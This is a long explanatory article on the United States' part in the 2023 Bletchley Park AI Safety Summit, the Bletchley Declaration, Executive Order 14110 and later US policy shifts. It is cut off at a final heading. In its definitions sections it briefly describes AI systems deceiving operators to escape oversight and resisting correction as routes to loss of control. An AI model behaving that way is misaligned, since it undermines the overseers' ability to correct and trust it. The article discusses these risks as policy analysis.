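# The United States at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

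## The summit, the American delegation and the order of events

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, the first meeting of governments on the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence. Delegates met at Bletchley Park, an estate about 50 miles from London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, alongside AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris and Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo. Most of the leading AI developers were American, so the British hosts could achieve little without US cooperation, which they had begun seeking five months earlier.

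### Sunak's plan and Biden's backing

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023 while visiting Washington. A week earlier, AI researchers and executives had signed a public warning that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, countries, companies and researchers would meet that autumn to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most serious risks.

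Sunak also hoped to persuade President Joe Biden that Britain should take a leading role. ITV's *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that he had in mind a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Five days later, Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) previewed a speech in which he would present Britain as both the intellectual and geographical home of AI regulation.

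Biden gave him part of this, endorsing a British-led gathering but not a British regulator. At their joint news conference on 8 June, transcribed in The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023), Biden said "we're looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall", meaning an effort to bring a group of nations together on a proposal for handling AI. Sunak said the two had agreed to work together on AI safety, including with other countries.

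Shortly before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) dropped the proposals for a global regulator and a CERN-style centre and said Britain would not "rush to regulate". He instead wanted a first international statement on the nature of the risks, an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and closer work with companies and other governments on testing models before release.

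### Why frontier AI, and what the terms mean

The hosts confined the summit to frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of their day. In the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, published on 25 September 2023, officials argued that such models were improving fast, that even their builders struggled to predict what they could do, and that hostile users might get hold of them. They planned for only about 100 participants and wanted a focused discussion. They left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to domestic policy and to forums already working on them, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

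There was also a diplomatic case for a separate meeting. Michael Frank, writing for the Washington think tank CSIS in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, pointed out that the existing forums either concentrated on other aspects of AI governance or drew their members from advanced economies. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, were not members of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI.

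British officials defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, to individuals, groups or nations. They set a narrower agenda for the summit, but the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme still included one roundtable on election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality, alongside others on misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control.

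Misuse is harm caused by people who use an AI system for a damaging purpose, for example when a terrorist group uses a model to help make a biological weapon. Loss of control is harm caused by a system that does not act as its makers intend and that they cannot correct, such as a model that deceives its operators to escape oversight. Both terms describe how harm happens, and either kind of harm can be small or enormous.

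Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, such as a cyberattack that cuts off power and hospitals across a whole country. Existential risk is the chance that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A pandemic that killed millions would be catastrophic but not existential. Sunak's example of existential risk was a "super intelligence" that humanity could no longer control at all. He placed this among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told the public not to lose sleep over it.

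Harris used "existential" more broadly. A White House official explained in a briefing that Harris was referring to current harms that can feel existential to the person suffering them (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*).

### Who went

The White House announced on 26 October that Harris would represent the United States and gave no reason for Biden's absence. It said she would argue for human, civil, labour and consumer rights, a place for civil society in AI policy, and accountability in the private sector. These priorities overlapped little with the British agenda.

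Biden's absence is weak evidence of American indifference, because other leaders also stayed away. Germany sent its vice chancellor and Australia its deputy prime minister (Green, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*), while the leaders of Japan and South Korea joined by video. Italy's prime minister and the president of the European Commission attended in person.

Raimondo spoke for the United States on the first day. Sandle and Holton, of Reuters, date her speech to Wednesday 1 November, and DatacenterDynamics places it in the opening session, where the Chinese computer scientist Wu Zhaohui also spoke. (That article incorrectly gives her title as "US Secretary of State for Commerce".) In the speech, she announced a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of her department.

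The rest of the delegation is harder to establish because the attendee list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance includes governments and organisations but no individual officials. Jane Hartley, the American ambassador, met Harris at the airport, and Harris thanked her at the start of the London speech. Phil Gordon, the vice president's national security adviser, talked to reporters on the flight home, so he was on the trip, but this doesn't show that he attended any summit session. Harris's husband, Doug Emhoff, attended her speech and had his own programme on countering hate and promoting gender equity.

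### 26 October to 2 November

The times below come from pool reports, which one journalist writes for the whole press corps. Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of October 31, 2023*, covered the flight to Britain. Bilbassy-Charters covered 1 November, and Green covered the second day of the summit. All times are London time, and those marked "scheduled" come from the vice president's published plan for the day.

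| When | What happened | Access for reporters |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Sunak speaks at the Royal Society, announces a UK AI Safety Institute and confirms that he has invited China; the White House announces Harris's trip | Speech open |
| 30 October | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | |
| 31 October, 7:37 pm | Harris lands at London Stansted | Open |
| 1 November, morning | The British government publishes the Bletchley Declaration; Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opens the summit; Raimondo speaks | Livestream of keynote speeches |
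| 1 November, 1:44 to 1:59 pm | Harris speaks at the US Embassy in London to about 250 guests | Open, with a livestream |
| 1 November, after the speech | Harris meets embassy staff | Closed |
| 1 November, 5:39 pm | Harris and Sunak exchange remarks at 10 Downing Street | Open for under three minutes |
| 1 November, evening | Harris and Sunak dine with their spouses and the delegation | Closed |
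| 2 November, 11:54 am | Harris reaches Bletchley Park, the last of the leaders to arrive | Open |
| 2 November, about 12:10 pm | Harris and 22 others pose for the group photograph | Open |
| 2 November, 12:30 pm (scheduled) | First session, with other leaders | One pool member for Sunak's opening remarks, then closed |
| 2 November, between sessions | Harris and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, discuss Gaza for about 20 minutes | Closed |
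| 2 November, 1:30 pm (scheduled) | Second session, with leaders, executives and civil society | Closed |
| 2 November, late afternoon | Harris takes questions for about 20 minutes | Open to the pool |
| 2 November, 4:57 pm | Harris's motorcade leaves for Stansted; her plane takes off at 7:18 pm | Open to the pool |

Harris was not at Bletchley on the first day. The Declaration was already out when she spoke in London. In that non-binding statement, 28 nations including the United States and China agreed to work together on potentially "catastrophic" risks, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2023). Donelan told delegates in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit* that they would spend the morning on the risks and the afternoon on what developers, governments and scientists should do about them. While they met, Harris argued at the embassy that AI safety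 had to cover everyday harms as well.

Harris's part in the summit is harder to judge because the 2 November discussions took place largely behind closed doors. Journalists saw a few minutes of the first session, in which Sunak praised American initiatives and Harris did not speak. For what she said later, the pool reports rely on a note that an unnamed White House official gave out in advance and on her own account afterwards. She told reporters that her message about the "full spectrum" of risks, the White House's phrase for all AI harms, had been well received, though she had an interest in saying so. On her way in, she had answered a shouted question about whether she thought the summit would make a difference ("I do. I do. We're working together"), but not the next one, about whether AI would "exterminate us".

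Harris also had business in Britain besides AI. A White House official called the meeting with Guterres a "priority" for her, and most of the questions Green recorded at the end of the day were about Israel, Gaza and aid to Ukraine.

Sunak closed the summit the same day. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced that like-minded governments and companies would work together to test new models before release, that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair the expert panel's first report, and that South Korea and France would host further summits. He credited the testing agreement partly to his and Harris's decision to set up national safety institutes. The United States also agreed to work with the British institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

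### Executive Order 14110

The American delegation arrived with a new domestic policy, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden had signed on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. The order's most concrete requirement applied to developers of the largest models. Using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were building, or intended to build, a "dual-use foundation model".

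The order defined that as a large, broadly trained model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The duty covered both misuse and loss of control, the summit's two chief concerns. Companies had to tell the government their training plans and security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its outputs), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

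Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines were all in one data centre, connected by a fast network, and could together reach 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. A cluster of that capacity, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model up to the main threshold. The rule required companies to give the government information, but not to wait for permission before releasing a model. At Bletchley, Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, described the rule more mildly, saying that her department would "ask"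 developers to disclose their safety measures.

Much of the order had nothing to do with frontier models. Its opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation ahead of national security. Its eight guiding principles commit the government to enforcing consumer protection law where AI is used, protecting privacy and workers, and not tolerating AI that disadvantages people already denied equal opportunity in hiring, housing or health care. Frank, at CSIS, called it a "broad, sprawling document" that was specific on only a few issues, including biosecurity.

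Donald Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after it was signed, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, includes some similar tasks, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new oversight of advanced models as voluntary.

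The executive order covered both bioweapons and housing discrimination, so it does not settle what the United States was trying to do at Bletchley, and observers have given three different answers. One is that the United States joined what the Carnegie Endowment (2023) presented as a diplomatic advance and, by signing the Declaration, accepted catastrophic risk as a concern it shared with other governments, including China's. Frank interpreted Harris's London speech as a politer version of the civil society case against the summit, which suggests that the Americans had come to broaden the meaning of AI safety to include harms people already suffer. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) described a contest between allies, in which the United States did not intend to cede much leadership on AI to Britain.

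## The view that the United States accepted catastrophic risk as a shared concern

On this view, the United States agreed with its hosts at Bletchley that the most advanced AI models might do catastrophic harm and that governments had to deal with that danger together. The public evidence is that the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, Raimondo spoke at the summit about the dangers of frontier models, and the American delegation joined a statement on testing new models before release. The view concerns very large-scale harm, so it can be true even if nobody in Washington believed that AI might end humanity.

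### The case for a breakthrough

Sunak made the argument in his closing speech on 2 November. He said that until that week the world "did not even have a shared understanding of the risks", but that every nation present had now signed a first international statement about them. The risks he listed included bias, misinformation, misuse and "even losing control of AI completely". He stressed above all that the signatories included all the leading AI powers, arguing that a serious strategy for AI safety had to begin with them.

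He had been more careful the day before. AP's *Nations pledge to work together to contain 'catastrophic' risks of artificial intelligence* (2023) quoted him calling the Declaration a "landmark achievement" in which the greatest AI powers agreed "on the urgency behind understanding the risks of AI". An agreement that the risks urgently need to be understood is weaker than an agreement to act on them, and the Declaration's wording fits the weaker one better.

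A week later, Cuéllar (2023), the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, made the case more fully in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*. He credited British officials with "a major diplomatic breakthrough" and wrote that the delegates acted because they recognised how fast the most advanced systems were improving. The computing power used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade, and the next generation of models might use ten times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4. One delegate from industry suggested that systems emerging between 2025 and 2030 could behave in rogue ways that would be hard to control. If worries like these moved the delegates, then the United States shared the concern as well as endorsing the communiqué.

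Cuéllar's organisation, Carnegie, had a seat in the closed final session with Sunak and Harris, and its staff had worked with the British on parts of the summit. It had also argued beforehand for an international expert panel and for testing models before release. Cuéllar was therefore well placed to know what delegates discussed, but he was also praising results that his own organisation had pressed for. He listed Biden's executive order among the actions that the summit "spurred", but this claim is weak. Biden signed the order before the summit opened, and the timing is equally consistent with the White House wanting to arrive with its own policy in place.

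Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, read the Declaration similarly on the day it came out. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), he called it evidence of an international consensus that frontier systems carry significant risks, with catastrophic harm possible if developers and governments do not prioritize safety. Hall and Ray (2023), of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, liked the summit's agenda much less but drew a similar conclusion about the signatures. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, they wrote that the Declaration showed that "countries across the ideological spectrum are worried" about harm from AI.

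### The Declaration, paragraph by paragraph

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, has ten paragraphs and a list of participants. The governments began by writing that AI "presents enormous global opportunities" and that everyone should design and use it safely and in a "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" way. In the second paragraph, they noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice, and said they hoped it would benefit public services, science and the climate.

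The third paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration covers everyday harms. The governments acknowledged "significant risks, including in those domains of daily life", and listed what needed attention: human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection, among others. They also noted the danger of manipulated and deceptive content. They called all these issues "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them", but in this paragraph they only welcomed the work of existing international bodies and set themselves no new task.

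The whole view depends on the fourth paragraph, which deals only with frontier AI. The governments defined frontier AI to include general-purpose models and also "relevant specific narrow AI" with dangerous capabilities. A model that only designs proteins could therefore qualify. They wrote that harm could come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human ...".

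The second half of that phrase refers, in diplomatic language, to a technical problem. Researchers call a system aligned when it pursues what its makers and users intend. Developers cannot write that intention directly into a model, so they train it on examples and feedback. The model may learn something slightly different, and the difference shows only in situations the training did not cover. If the system can also act on its own and resist correction, the misalignment becomes a loss of control. The governments did not explain this, but they did write that the capabilities of frontier models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", which is the main reason researchers give for worrying about loss of control.

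In the Bletchley Declaration, the United States and the other signatories said they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and frontier systems that might amplify disinformation. They also said, in the declaration's best-known sentence, that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Deliberate harm corresponds to misuse and unintentional harm to problems of control, so the governments described both as potentially catastrophic.

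In the two paragraphs on risk, the governments agreed that it was urgent to address everyday harms and "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of frontier risks and of possible actions. They expressed more urgency about frontier risks but called for a stronger response to everyday harms. One paragraph could therefore be quoted to show that Washington had put catastrophic risk first, and the other to deny it.

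The rest of the text supports the first reading. In the fifth paragraph, the governments resolved to work together through existing bodies on "the broad range of risks posed by AI". For frontier risks they went further, resolving to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation and to bring in more countries, including through future AI Safety Summits. The sixth paragraph discusses the role that companies, civil society and universities should play, and help for developing countries.

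In the seventh paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, the governments said that developers of "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and named safety testing and evaluations as ways to meet it. They encouraged those developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". Most of these developers were American, so the Biden administration was endorsing an international statement about the duties of its own industry.

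In the eighth paragraph, the governments set an agenda "for addressing frontier AI risk". The document has no separate agenda for everyday harms. Together, the governments would identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop policies to match, with better tools for testing and more expertise inside government. In the ninth paragraph, they resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. In the last, they promised to keep talking, continue research on frontier safety and meet again in 2024.

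The governments hedged most of these promises. They agreed to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" and to collaborate "as appropriate while recognising our approaches may differ", and they twice reserved the right to proceed according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". "As appropriate" occurs three times and "where appropriate" twice. This wording allowed a country to sign, commission some research, write no new rule and still keep its commitments. Robert Trager, director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a related complaint on the day in the University of Oxford's *Leading AI nations convene for day one of the UK AI Summit* (2023), saying that the signatories resolved to work together but gave few details of how.

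### No legal force, and no mention of extinction

One objection to this view is that such a text proves very little. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* called the Declaration "well-intentioned but apparently non-binding". It is indeed non-binding, with no provisions for ratification, monitoring or penalties, and its only deadline is the next meeting. The British government publishes it as a policy paper. It ends with a list headed "The countries represented were" and has no signature blocks. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year later, although the text has no procedure for joining.

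Another complaint is that the governments left out extinction, the danger that had brought many people to the subject. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) reported that Sunak said on 26 October that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Declaration he published six days later contains neither "extinction" nor "existential". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, complained in *On the UK Summit* that the Declaration "neglected existential risk". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* pointed out that the wording stops short of AI takeover or the death of everyone.

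The commenter graded the wording "maybe B+" and rated the number and importance of the signatories higher. Mowshowitz called the summit a success, mainly because South Korea and France had promised further summits, and he was pleased that the largest AI companies had published safety policies.

The Declaration does not use the word "existential", so it cannot prove that the United States accepted existential risk in the strict sense. A government could sign the sentence on catastrophic harm whether it feared extinction or thought extinction was far-fetched and had cyberattacks in mind. But this section's view depends only on a shared concern about catastrophe, which the Declaration states explicitly, along with concern about loss of control.

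The lack of legal force is a more serious problem. Governments can sincerely hold a concern without a treaty, but signing something that doesn't bind them is poor evidence that they do. Hall and Ray gave a reason to be suspicious in this case. They suggested that "nebulous long-term risks" may bring countries together more easily than present disputes over copyright, misinformation and elections, and may also generate good press. If they are right, the governments agreed about catastrophe partly because agreeing required so little of them.

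For most of the 28 countries that suspicion is hard to dispel. It is somewhat easier to dispel for the United States, because the executive order had already placed a legal reporting duty on developers, which covered loss of control as well as misuse. That is reasonable evidence that the Biden administration took the risks in the fourth paragraph seriously, though not that it ranked them above everything else, since the order also dealt at length with discrimination, consumers and workers.

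The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) does not settle the ranking either. It reports that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". It also records "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised" and calls to tackle current harms with the same energy. It does not attribute any of these opinions to a particular country.

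### What Raimondo said

Raimondo came closer to the British framing than any other American official at the summit. She told the delegates that they had come to address "the unique dangers of the most advanced AI". She gave two causes, misuse and "risks these systems may not operate as we intend", which are the same two routes to harm that the Declaration describes.

The word "unique" implies that frontier models bring dangers of their own, beyond more of the harms that ordinary software already causes. Raimondo's prepared text also has no passage on discrimination, fraud, disinformation or jobs, which Harris was about to raise in London. However, Raimondo did not use the words "catastrophic" or "extinction". She said that the Biden administration wanted to manage AI's risks "so that we can maximize its potential".

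Most of the speech lists American measures: the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies, the executive order, the new safety institute and a planned partnership with the British one. Towards the end she looked ahead to shared information, joint research and "ultimately policy alignment across the globe on advanced AI". Policy alignment goes beyond the Declaration, in which the governments had been careful to allow for different national approaches.

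She then said that in the nuclear age, "superpowers came together to cooperate and formulate global mechanisms of ...". AI, she said, was "an even more complex problem" because it involved every nation and the private sector. This passage is the speech's best support for the view that Washington accepted catastrophic risk. A cabinet secretary was comparing AI to the most destructive technology of the previous century and arguing that rivals who had cooperated on nuclear weapons could cooperate on AI.

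Raimondo herself conceded one limit of the comparison, which is that governments built and held nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build frontier models. Assurance is also harder than she made it sound. In arms control, it means that each side has some way to check that the other is keeping its word, and the Declaration provides no way to do this. According to Cuéllar, participants in the final closed session discussed how to "trust but verify", the phrase Ronald Reagan made famous in talks with the Soviet Union, but this was one of several daunting questions that remained open.

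By the end of the speech, Raimondo had also dropped half of the danger she mentioned at the start, the possibility that an AI system's own makers could not control it. She called on every country to prevent misuse and keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. That is the logic of non-proliferation, which keeps weapons from terrorists and hostile states but does not protect against a system its makers cannot control.

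The Commerce Department published the speech "as prepared for delivery", but Raimondo departed from that text when she spoke. Hall and Ray quoted the prepared version of her sentence about nations that "compete vigorously", while Murad Hemmadi, who reported from the summit for the Canadian news site The Logic, heard a blunter one. The differences below come from his article, *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network* (2023), and from Sandle and Holton's report for Reuters.

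| Subject | Prepared text | On stage | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | "Even as nations compete vigorously, we can and must search for global solutions" | "We will compete as nations" | Hemmadi |
| Misuse | Every country must commit to preventing it | "It requires us to do everything we can" to prevent it | Hemmadi |
| Industry | The institute's consortium will include partners from academia, industry and non-profits | "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up" | Sandle and Holton |
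| The British institute | "We are eager to begin our work together" | "We have to get to work together" | Sandle and Holton |

The changes make her sound more urgent and a little more competitive without altering the argument. Hemmadi confirms that she called AI safety a global problem and cited the precedent of nuclear weapons. But neither report includes the line about "unique dangers", so the evidence for that phrase comes from the script.

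Raimondo's later conduct supports taking the speech at face value. In 2024 she signed the promised partnership with Britain, which she traced to her commitment at Bletchley in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*. That May, in a broadcast carried by WHRO (2024), she told an interviewer that the United States and China might agree on a common standard to stop AI from contributing to nuclear weapons or bioterrorism, because "No one in the world wants that to happen." She was still making the same case in November 2024, a year after the summit, when TIME reported that she told an international meeting of safety institutes, "We can't release models that are going to endanger people". She had no legal power to stop a company from releasing such models.

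### The statement on testing new models

On the second day, a smaller group discussed who should test frontier models. The result was the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It names the United States and nine other countries, but not China, along with the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Until then, only the companies had tested the safety of their own models, as Sunak complained in his closing speech. The participants now accepted that developers would still design and run their own safety tests, but governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluated the frontier models "developed within their countries", under national law. These evaluations would look for potentially harmful capabilities, above all those that threatened national security or public safety or could do significant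 harm to society. Governments would then share the results, when it was safe to do so, with other countries where the company planned to release the model.

The testing arrangement gave the United States the largest role. Eight of the ten companies had their headquarters there, and a ninth, Google DeepMind, belonged to an American company. The tenth, Mistral AI, was French. An American endorsement of testing therefore meant more than one from a country with no frontier developer. The arrangement also left oversight of American models to the United States, which would suit both a government that shared the concern about catastrophic risk and one that preferred not to let other countries regulate its companies.

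Participants wanted the tests "before and after" deployment. Testing before release can catch a dangerous capability while the developer still controls access to the model. It cannot reveal every risk, partly because some risks depend on where a model is used, as the British chair's summary notes. A system that is harmless as a writing aid may be dangerous once an engineer connects it to a power grid. Participants suggested that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch.

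Governments made modest commitments in response, and framed them as plans. They "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in their own testing capacity, and "will plan to collaborate" and share outcomes. They would also plan to develop best practices, explore staff exchanges, arrange joint research and work towards shared methods, with common standards to follow "in due course". The only concrete deliverable was an evaluation process, which Britain's new institute was to have ready in time for the next generation of models.

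The testing statement also has a lower status than the Declaration. Its full title describes it as a "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", meaning that the British government, as chair, recorded what it understood participants to have agreed. British officials described the outcome more boldly in the chair's summary, writing that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of new models before release, and Sunak called it "a landmark agreement". In the testing statement itself, governments committed only to ensuring that someone carried out external evaluations, and nobody committed to holding back a model that failed.

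Cuéllar went further, wrongly writing that 28 governments, including China, Brazil, India and Indonesia, had joined the commitment to test models before release. Those four had endorsed the Declaration, in which governments call testing a responsibility of developers and list tools for it on their agenda, but they took no part in the testing statement. The error considerably weakens his claim of a breakthrough, since the agreement with the most practical content was among American allies and partners. It matters less for the American position, because the United States joined both agreements.

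Delegates discussed stronger measures but put them off. According to the chair's summary, several suggested that governments would eventually have to turn voluntary commitments into law. One participant proposed that in some circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, with "gates" to pass before release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training. The summary does not identify who proposed what, so these proposals are not evidence of what the United States supported or opposed.

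The testing statement is therefore evidence of concern and direction, but poor evidence of commitment. For the United States, it did go somewhat beyond domestic policy. The executive order already required companies to give the federal government the results of their own safety tests. At Bletchley, the American delegation also accepted that outsiders should run tests and that the results partly concerned other countries.

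### Vance's repudiation in Paris

Critics on the American right complained that the Bletchley summit had conceded too much to fear. Vice President JD Vance made this argument to many of the same governments on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor that France had promised to host. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", he began, in a recording broadcast by NPR's Shivaram (2025). He said that AI safety had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier, and that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity".

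Vance then told the audience that conferences on new technology tend to be "too risk averse" and that AI called for the opposite, according to Turning Point USA's *Vice President JD Vance speaks at AI Summit in Paris*. Dawn (2025) reported that he wanted governments to put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety and urged Europeans to look at the technology "with optimism, rather than trepidation". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a "full-throated rejection" of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should restrict a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe.

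This is not a very persuasive criticism of what the United States signed in 2023. The Declaration opens with AI's opportunities and places no restrictions on any company. Its signatories recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and the suggestion that governments might sometimes presume models dangerous until proven safe remained a topic for later discussion. Vance mostly criticized European law, and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated that as the point of the speech. He could fairly object, however, to the order of priorities, because governments at Bletchley had started a new series of meetings centered on AI's dangers.

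Vance's speech nevertheless marked an unmistakable change in American policy. Raimondo had spoken at the first summit about the unique dangers of frontier AI, and Vance said at the third that he would not discuss them. His speech is largely consistent with the view that the United States accepted catastrophic risk as a shared concern in 2023, since he would hardly have singled out the earlier summit's title if it had meant nothing. But it shows that this was the Biden administration's position. That administration had accepted catastrophic risk as a matter for international cooperation in a form that its successors could drop without withdrawing from anything.

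The United States also declined to sign the Paris summit's final text. More than 60 governments, including China and the EU, signed it, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). There is little evidence that the US refusal was a second repudiation of Bletchley, as the Paris text was a different sort of document. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) gives its title as a statement on "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence", and the opening paragraph of the version that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published is about the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals.

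The American delegation gave no immediate explanation. Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, noted common speculation that the Americans disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. He also cited a report in The Times that they had insisted beforehand on no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. If that report is right, the new administration did object to the subject of Bletchley, but the French draft had already gone much of the way to meeting that objection. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the draft a "vague, fluffy document" that made only a cursory allusion to Bletchley's aims, and wrote that speakers, from the opening address on, dismissed existential risk as science fiction.

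Some who refused or opposed the text did so because it was too weak on safety. Britain, the host of Bletchley, declined to sign partly because it said the statement did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The Future of Life Institute, which is led by the physicist Max Tegmark and campaigns for limits on advanced AI, urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Refusing to sign therefore cannot by itself count as a rejection of safety, and the speech is better evidence of one.

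By September 2026 the administration was sending mixed messages about catastrophic risk. Trump called recent concerns about AI a "hoax" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026), then signed a voluntary safety accord with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Vance dismissed the fear of a "Skynet"-like AI that seizes nuclear weapons but warned that frontier models already posed serious cybersecurity risks (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026).

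## The view that AI safety must cover everyday harms as well

Harris agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe, but in London on 1 November 2023 she argued that preventing one would not be enough to make AI safe, because systems in ordinary use were already depriving people of health care and liberty and eroding their trust in the news. People who held this view could accept what Raimondo told the delegates at Bletchley the same day, but they objected that the summit treated one part of AI safety as the whole.

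### The argument of the London speech

Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with the dangers her British hosts had chosen to focus on. She told her audience at the US Embassy that AI might enable cyberattacks "at a scale beyond anything we have seen before" or biological weapons that endangered millions of lives. People often call these threats existential, she said, because they could endanger humanity's existence. She called them profound "without question" and said they demanded global action. Both examples involve misuse, and she did not mention loss of control, the summit's other main concern.

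Harris then turned to people whom AI was already harming. Her examples were an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes (fake images of real people made with AI), and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition software. After each example, she asked whether that was not existential for the person or their family. Finally, she asked, if a flood of AI-made falsehoods leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction, "is that not existential for democracy?"

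She used these cases to define AI safety as addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people. She said governments could make AI "truly safe" only by managing all of these risks.

Harris's unstated assumption is that a threat matters because of what people could lose. A man imprisoned for someone else's crime has already lost most of what a catastrophe would take from him. If the mere possibility of such a loss obliges governments to act, an actual loss does too.

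Harris's conclusion does not depend on the word "existential", although one obvious objection is that she used it in two senses. No wrongful imprisonment is existential in the strict sense, but she was just as loose about the first group of threats, since a weapon that killed millions need not end humanity. She said that present harms "also" demand action, and for that they need only be serious, not as bad as extinction. Her argument does not settle how a government should divide its money and attention between present harms and the first group of threats, which was what much of the quarrel over the summit was about.

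*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), later defended a similar definition, under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They wrote that many researchers would probably agree if asked, but that in practice the field tends to treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. They thought this mattered because a field's boundaries affect who works together, which research people take seriously and whom politicians consult as experts, and they wanted every effort to reduce harm judged on its merits. Someone who fears catastrophe most can accept all of this and still put catastrophe first, but has to argue for that ranking because it doesn't follow from the definition.

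### "Existential to whom?"

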